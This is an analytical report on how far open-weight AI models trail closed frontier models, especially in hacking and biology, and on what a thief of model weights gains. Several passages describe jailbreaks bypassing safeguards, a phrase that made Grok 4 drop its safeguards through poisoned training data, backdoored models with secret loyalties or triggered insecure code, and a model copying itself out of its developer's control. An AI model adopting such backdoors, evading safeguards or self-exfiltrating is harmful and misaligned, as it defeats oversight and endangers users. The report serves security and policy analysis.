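CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but some of that drop may come from a change in CAISI's tests between the two evaluations. The GLM-5.2 results leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most percentage points. On tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 was slightly better at hacking, and their PortBench scores were too close to separate. For hacking alone, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 6–10 months in 2025 and 4–7 months in 2026 (Clark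 (2026), in *Import AI 465*).

Dborin found that the average lag across 18 tests from one firm stayed at just under five months for the whole period. On that firm's Intelligence Index alone, the lag had been falling since about the summer of 2024. Much of the difference comes from programming, where the lag on the firm's coding index fell from 15 months to one or two. The lag on most other tests rose moderately. In an average of 18 tests, a fall of about 13.5 months on one would offset a rise of 0.8 months on each of the other 17.

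Measuring how long open models took to match each performance level closed models reached on the 17 benchmarks suggests that the lag is growing. It was smallest around the release of R1 and has increased since on both the public and the private benchmarks. The two sets don't overlap, so the trend is less likely to be a fluke of one test. But the data end around DeepSeek V4 Pro and leave out GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which all did well on Artificial Analysis's indices.

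Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from 3.5 months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Epoch AI calls the newer gap slightly larger, but the earlier average has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the two figures are consistent with no change. Measured in ECI points, the average gap rose from seven to eight. By 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Mozilla counted a gap of five ECI points. However, the gap on a single day is weak evidence of a trend, because every major release changes it.

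Any recent shrinking of the lag might be partly due to closed developers waiting longer to release their models. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic held back their strongest models in 2026, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Claude Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, as they assume, Anthropic released Fable 5 only 114 days later. The delay got shorter between these two examples, so it would not explain a shrinking lag.

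The results are more consistent when programming is considered separately. Open-weight models have caught up fastest in programming and agent work, and indices that weight these skills heavily show a shrinking lag, while broad averages and private tests mostly do not. The exception is the set of agent tests on which Cloutier and colleagues found that the lag had halved, but those tests also consist largely of programming and computer use.

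### What became of the extrapolations

Dborin projected a lag of zero for 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, but this does not directly test the projection, because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin used the Intelligence Index. Dborin himself used the 18-test average to show how fragile such a forecast is.

Results on the Intelligence Index itself also went against the forecast. The best open-weight model was nine points behind the top closed models in June and three points behind on 1 September. In late October, before its weights were public, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). The index's tests change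 between versions, so these gaps are not strictly comparable, but they don't look like a steady approach to zero.

Mozilla's figures contain another forecast, although the report does not spell it out. On its fit to the METR data, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, while for closed models it doubles every 5.5 months. In one month, open-weight models make 1/3.9 of a doubling. Closed models needed 5.5/3.9 months, or 1.41 months, to cover the same ground. The lag therefore shrinks by 0.41 months every month:

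lag after t months = 4.4 − 0.41t

It would be 1.9 months after half a year and would reach zero after a little under 11 months, in the summer of 2027.

A small change in the doubling time assumed for closed models almost eliminates the narrowing of the lag. scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models in software engineering at about four months. If that figure is right for closed models and the doubling time for open-weight models stays at 3.9 months, a lag of 4.4 months shrinks only to 4.1 in a year. Mozilla, which supports open models, describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

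Trend lines on ECI and the Intelligence Index give opposite forecasts. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted one line to the ECI scores of the leading American models and another to those of the leading Chinese models, and found that the lines never meet. The same method applied to the Intelligence Index projected that Chinese models would lead by late 2027.

scaling01 also tried to estimate a forward-looking lag. Claude Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, so scaling01 derived one of about 161 from Anthropic's data. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. That is roughly twice the backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months that scaling01 found for Kimi K3 on the same index.

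Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a partial check on the forecast. It scored higher on the Progress Index than Fable 5, which scaling01 considers almost as capable as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 and just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so open-weight models were quicker on this index than forecast. But they have always looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's indices than on ECI, and this comparison does not show when one will reach 161 on ECI.

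### American and Chinese open-weight models

Most of the estimates above depend on models from Chinese developers. On 3 December 2026, Raschka gave Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, a score of 368 on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, scored 323. Kimi's lag was 93 days and Ergo's was 177, a difference of almost three months. Amazon had published Ergo's weights only two days earlier, and until then the best American open-weight model was presumably further behind.

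The American model Llama 3.1 405B led the open-weight field in mid-2024. Since then, the lag in the 17-benchmark comparison is almost the same when only Chinese open-weight models are counted, which means that open-weight models from other countries have rarely been the first to reach a new level.

The gap between American and Chinese open-weight models was similar in 2025 and late 2026. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 140.8 ECI points, while a Qwen3 model Alibaba released 11 days earlier has 145.8. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so a five-point gap equals about four months of progress. CAISI (2025) compared gpt-oss with a later Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found Kimi well ahead at fixing software (56% against 43%) but behind on one of two hacking tests.

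An organisation that will use only American weights therefore faces a lag about twice as long as the headline figure. Everyone else would face the same lag if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

### Claims that hold across the methods

Every estimate for 2026 puts the lag in general capability at ten months or less. Private tests give the longest lags, but even these are shorter than the 14 to 16 months that open-weight models took to match GPT-4. Closed models remain ahead, although open-weight models have matched them on particular tests and composite scores. At the start of December 2026, closed models led on both of Artificial Analysis's indices.

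The measured lag is also longer when someone other than the developer picks the tests, as it was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It is longer still when the test questions are private. An estimate of one or two months is therefore weak evidence unless it comes from a broad set of independent tests.

The fourth premise of the argument about public models is that the lag is short and shrinking. The data support a shrinking lag for programming. They do not establish a direction for general capability since R1, because the answer changes with the index, the starting date and the treatment of closed models that developers hold back. A lab estimating how soon a stolen model would have a free equivalent should allow for about two to ten months after the model's public release, and has no good reason to expect that range to fall soon.

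## Is the lag the same for hacking and biology?

The range of two to ten months is for general ability, an average over many skills, most of them harmless. The case for weight security rests largely on dangerous abilities, especially hacking and help with biological weapons, so the argument about public models holds only if open-weight models catch up in those abilities. The general lag understates what security protects if they catch up later in hacking than in general ability, and overstates it if they catch up sooner.

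A commentary on Lawfare, a US site about law and national security, already makes the argument about hacking specifically. It advises governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

### The British tests of July 2026

The most detailed public measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography, at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen need only a technical background, while eight usually need someone with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts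 at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was at least seven months. AISI's overall estimate from both kinds of test is a lag of 4 to 7 months, which fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

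AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls partway through, the test doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. No one defends the simulated network, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns against applying the results to other abilities.

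The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so these are not the exact costs of its tests. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with a cheaper model, which would shorten the lag wherever extra attempts help.

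In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The lag in hacking had therefore shrunk, but this comparison included only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The study could not predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

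Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, a version of the general index for hacking, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had been following that trend five months behind and kept the same pace, they would have needed about a year to match Mythos Preview.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest steps

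Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind the best American models on one general index, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind in hacking when they tested it in July 2026. One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to taking control of the program.

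Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 didn't reach the highest level, where the attacker can run any code they like, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models reached it on 20 on average. Because the score gives credit for earlier stages, a model can score 32% without ever completing an attack.

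On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. An unreliable model may still be good enough for someone who can keep trying. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. But one success in ten is a very rough estimate of that rate, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

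General tests would not have predicted Kimi K3's result on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, but CAISI scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, six points below the 38% it had given Opus 4.8 earlier that month. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between them.

UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary. Their figure for Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They also turned off the American models' usual filters, so someone who had stolen the weights would get these models' results, but ordinary customers would not.

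The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking. An American official had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about advanced hacking for Kimi K3 to learn from. This explanation fits the results but is a conjecture.

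### GLM-5.3

An open-weight model with much better hacking skills appeared about a month after Kimi K3's weights were published. Z.ai announced the model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

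Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), suggest that the lag varies even within hacking. GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark), but well behind at building attacks from them (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench).

In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

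Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), came twelve days later. It found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software without human help. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early April, so an open-weight model came close to it on this measure in a little under five months. If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview by mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, a thief who took it then would have had a lead of more than six months.

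Anthropic sells closed models and restricts access to Mythos, so it has a commercial interest in presenting a free rival as dangerous. But other figures also suggest that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at hacking. In July, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57% on ExploitBench, and three separate tests of GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark gave between 52% and 61%. The 61% is CAISI's score and counts the best of three attempts at each task.

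The lowest figure comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 initially scored 0.61 out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80, which would have suggested that open-weight models were getting worse at hacking. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings in the software around the model, it scored 8.34, while GLM-5.2 rose only to 3.37.

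| Tester | Model | ExploitBench score | Tasks at the highest level, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 |
| | Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 |
| | Leading American models | 76% | 20 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 21% | 0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 1 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 52% | 8 |

The Japanese definition of the highest level is slightly broader, and one of GLM-5.3's eight successes would not have counted in the British and American test. Even so, GLM-5.3 reached a level that no open-weight model in the July test had reached. Four weeks earlier, the Japanese institute had reported that advanced attack-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That finding was about GLM-5.2 and was already out of date when the institute published it, because GLM-5.3 had been available since August.

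These tests use flaws that are already public, so a model may remember the answer from its training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular checked for this in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs Irregular examined, though in some it only supported something the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether memory makes the lag look shorter or longer.

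ExploitBench also runs V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser. In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a real browser, Firefox. The model produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

GLM-5.3 did less well at whole attacks than at single flaws. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

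### Comparing hacking with general ability

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does. It finds that GLM-5.3 scores the same on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
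| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 may differ partly because they count back from different dates. Counting back six to seven months from the release of the weights in late August gives a date in early 2026, before Mythos Preview, while counting from mid-October gives roughly the date Anthropic announced that model. The choice of tests probably matters too, as it does for general ability.

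It isn't clear whether the lag is longer in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI found the reverse, with a lag of six to seven months for hacking and an average of four for general ability in early 2026. But under its stricter rule for when an open model matches a closed one, the general lag was six months, which nearly removes the difference. Individual models vary more than these averages. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested, while GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, and did so sooner than the old trend implied.

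If the worry is that a stolen model will be used for hacking, a reasonable estimate is that a similar ability will become public four to seven months after the closed model's release. The estimate should be longer if the harm depends on carrying out a whole attack reliably. The tests are also some evidence against the picture in the Lawfare commentary. By late August, people could download a model close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, but on Z.ai's own figures GLM-5.3 was still well short of Mythos 5.

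### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. That estimate is too vague to compare with the hacking estimates.

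Refusals also make such comparisons difficult, because testers can't measure how far ahead a closed model is if it refuses the tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking ones that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark. Government institutes avoid some of this problem because developers give them versions of their models with the filters turned off.

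CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. The test measures only whether a model answers and how much relevant detail it gives. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave detailed but useless instructions would look dangerous.

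The closest thing to a biology score in CAISI's ability tests is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview scored 93%. This suggests almost no lag in textbook science, but both scores are near the maximum, and the questions don't test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

Some broad studies of dangerous abilities leave out biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five areas, including hacking and persuasion, but not biology. An earlier round of these tests covered biological and chemical risks.

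The lag of four to seven months for hacking may not apply to biology. The lag in biology could be longer, because hacking relies heavily on programming, where open-weight models have caught up fastest, and practical biology does not. It could also be shorter, if the most important factor is published knowledge that every large model already has.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

Two models with the same abilities can differ in how much they help an attacker. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, watch for suspicious use and ban users. Developers can't do any of this when people download a model's weights and run it themselves. The remaining protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and AISI notes that this training is often easy to reverse.

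Z.ai used several of these approaches. Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is built into the file that people download. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on the Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks Irregular's testers gave it, so they did not need to bypass any safeguards.

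Some open-weight models refuse openly malicious requests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 such requests about hacking, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Yet it never refused to build attacks for ExploitBench, where the requests did not sound criminal. Kimi K3 also attempted similar work despite its safeguards.

The safeguards on closed models can be broken too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of tricks that worked against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses for every user at once, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

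When a closed model learns to hack, its filters keep much of that ability from the public. Most attackers who haven't stolen the model therefore often can't use the ability freely until an open-weight model catches up.

### How developers' choices affect the lag

Developers could avoid some of this risk by leaving hacking material out of a model's training data. Kimi K3 was weak at building attacks but strong at much else. If The Decoder's conjecture is right that it learned little about hacking from Fable's outputs, it shows roughly what such a model would be like.

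Leaving material out of a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because someone who wants the ability back has to supply the missing material and train the model on it. But a developer may not be able to make a model good at programming without also making it better at hacking.

Z.ai, by contrast, chose to train GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. So the lag in hacking depends partly on what developers choose to teach their models.

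This makes the lag in a dangerous ability harder to forecast than the general lag. If every open-weight developer removed hacking material, the lag in hacking would probably grow even if the general lag stayed the same. But that lag depends on the best open-weight model at hacking, so one developer's restraint has little effect if another publishes an equally capable model. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking stopped affecting the lag about a month after its weights came out, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

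## What can a thief get that a downloader cannot?

The second premise of the argument about public models is that a capability someone steals today will be free to download a few months later. How far this is true depends on what the thief wants the model for. Dave Banerjee lists seven reasons to steal a frontier model's weights, and a free model removes only some of them.

### Seven reasons to steal weights

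Banerjee's list includes two things he thinks a thief would mostly fail to get. One is income from selling access to the stolen model. A state like Russia has too few graphics processors to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee expects that if a thief offered a better model than any on the market, the developer would release its own best model and win the customers back. Open-weight models make this business even less attractive because any hosting company can sell access to them.

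A thief might also learn how to build better models. A downloader can't get the same knowledge from a free model, because its weights reveal only its own design. But Banerjee thinks weights reveal little beyond a model's architecture, so a thief wouldn't learn much from them. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief could use the model to find out what they contain. A reader of his post doubted that developers train models on such documents.

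Some thieves want to use a model for mass surveillance or weapons development after removing its safety training. They can do the same with an open-weight model once a good enough one appears. Until then, they have an advantage over both downloaders and paying customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate AI systems that pass customers' requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, and a thief with the weights would not have to get past them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also describes a "helpful only" version of that model with no safeguards, so a thief who stole that version would have no safety training to remove.

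A thief might also sell the weights to another state. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more but doubts that figure, partly because open-weight models are so close behind. If the lead is four months, a buyer paying $100 million would spend $25 million for each month of it, and the weights would lose value while the two sides negotiated. He assumes that only countries racing to build human-level AI would be interested.

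Someone who believes all models should be public might steal one to publish it. An open-weight model of the same quality would have arrived anyway, so the leak only brings the date forward. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to steal and publish a model, because the diplomatic damage would be serious and the developer could recognise its own model. For example, the developer could train the model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into the suspected copy.

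A model might also copy itself out of its developer's control, and a free model of similar ability does nothing to prevent that.

The remaining reason to steal a model is to get it before its developer releases it, and Banerjee sees decent value in theft for this purpose. This is also the main exception to the second premise, because published estimates of the lag don't include the time before release.

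### Adding the time before release

A thief can take a model while only the developer's staff have it, so

thief's longest lead = time before release + published lag

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because Anthropic has disclosed that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, for defending important software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Fable 5 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the model a thief could have taken earlier.

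On the Progress Index, the measure that Raschka uses, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A thief's lead up to that day would have depended on the date of the theft:

| Date of theft | What had happened | Lead until 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview | 253 days (8.3 months) |
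| 7 April | Selected partners got access | 211 days (6.9 months) |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone | 148 days (4.9 months) |

The published lag covers only the last row. The thief's longest lead was 105 days longer.

The 253-day figure is probably a little too high. The version a thief could have taken in February was an early one, not the finished model. Another open-weight model may also have passed Mythos Preview before November. In late August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks on software, about six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

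The release date in this case is open to dispute, but the total is the same either way. Three days after the launch, the American government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July. If we count that as the release date, the published lag falls to 126 days and the time before release rises to 127, which still add up to 253. When a developer holds a model back for longer, open-weight models look closer to the frontier, but the thief's lead is no shorter.

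Adding Anthropic's 105-day delay to the average lag of four months that Epoch AI found for early 2026 gives about seven and a half months. Using the wider range of two to ten months gives roughly five and a half to thirteen and a half. The 105 days come from one model, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and the delay varies a great deal. OpenAI, for example, took about seven months to release GPT-4 after finishing its training.

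Outsiders usually can't tell how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. In December 2026, Raschka noted only that labs may have reached their public models' scores earlier with private ones. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a clearer case. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, still months from release, that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

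Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and public models to widen. A company whose model can do research has good reason to keep it from competitors. The capability gap could also widen even if delays don't get longer. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that a developer holds back for three and a half months is about 4 points ahead of the public frontier. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the same delay would put the model about 8 points ahead.

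### Stolen models that speed up AI research

Using a stolen model for hacking gives a thief an advantage only until everyone can download an equally good one, but a thief who uses it to develop AI will have built better models by then, and will still have them. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal it, run it in its own laboratories and overtake the leader.

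Suppose that the stolen model multiplies the pace of the thief's research by m, and that the head start lasts h months. In that time the thief makes as much progress as would otherwise have taken m × h months, so

lasting gain = (m − 1) × h

Doubling the pace during a head start of 8.3 months gives a lasting gain of 8.3 months, and Banerjee's factor of five gives about 33 months. A rival that started six months behind and doubled its pace would catch up before the free equivalent appeared if the leader did not speed up. In practice, the leader has the same model and will use it. If both double their pace, the rival stays six months behind, whereas it would fall 14 months behind if only the leader doubled its pace.

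The gain depends heavily on m, which was probably modest in early 2026. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger.

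These figures allow a rough estimate of m. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and productivity must rise fortyfold to double progress, then a fourfold rise in productivity makes m about 1.3. Over 8.3 months, the lasting gain is two and a half months. A rival that already uses an open-weight model would gain less from a stolen research assistant. If the free model doubles the rival's researchers' productivity, the stolen one only doubles it again, so m falls to about 1.14 and the gain to just over a month.

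The fourfold figure is also only the staff's own impression. METR (2026) also cites a self-reported estimate of about twofold and notes that both sources urge caution. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code its staff merged, but METR points out that more code does not easily translate into more research. Anthropic also found that several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major contribution on its own were overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

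There were signs that this could change quickly. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had found two. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Developers have since released better models.

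In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for worrying about this kind of theft. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much. He most feared the theft of a model that could do the work of AI researchers, just as such models were about to make progress much faster. China could then automate its own research, which would erase even a large American lead. In terms of the formula, he expected m to become very large. A free equivalent released some months later would not undo the effect, because both countries would already have moved well beyond it.

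A country that relies on downloading free models remains a fast follower. Delaney and Acharya argue that to reach the frontier by theft, it must steal internal models as soon as they are trained, because waiting for the public release would put it months behind.

### Secrets and data taken in the same breach

Banerjee writes that anyone able to steal a model's weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. Delaney and Acharya write that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

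A thief can use stolen weights at once, but can apply a better training method to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this repeated benefit a "generative advantage" in RAND's report on algorithmic secrets. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who learned a year's worth of those improvements could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

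Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before researchers published it could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a working model.

Algorithmic secrets lose value too, because other researchers may discover them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A thief also needs computing power, data and engineers to apply the secrets, but one who lacks these could sell them to someone better equipped.

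Securing a model's weights helps protect the unpublished methods used to build it. RAND's security scale for such secrets requires a developer to secure its weights first and then add further measures, and the weights can reveal some of the methods. So guarding a model may still be worthwhile after an open-weight model has matched it, if the same security protects methods that nobody has published.

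A downloader also does not get the training data. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on a mix that included private datasets and text written by other models. Open-weight developers often keep their training data secret, so someone who downloaded an equally good model would still not get such a collection for training the next one.

A thief might get customers' data, which would be no less private if an open-weight model matched Claude. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It logs every time staff look at the data and almost always deletes it after the 30 days, but a successful intruder might still find a month of customers' requests.

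### Tampering

Some intruders want to change a model rather than copy it. A free open-weight model is no use to them, because their plan depends on other people continuing to use the model they have altered. Security specialists call protection against such changes "integrity" and keeping things secret "confidentiality". *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that integrity gets too little attention, while confidentiality gets at least some.

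In a separate essay on tampering, Banerjee divides these attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour. A subverted model might write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. In the case that worries him most, the model would be secretly loyal to one person or state and work for them in every situation. He thinks current models are not intelligent or aware enough to do this well, but later ones may be.

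Someone who downloads a free model may also get one with secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. Auditors who can only question the model and read its answers may miss them.

Laboratory security stops some of these attacks, but it cannot stop people from adding to the huge amounts of public text that models learn from. Banerjee's example is Grok 4, which xAI trained on posts from the social network X. Many of those posts contained tricks that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had devised for getting round safeguards. Typing "!Pliny" was then enough to make Grok 4 drop its safeguards, although Pliny had not planned this or broken into any systems.

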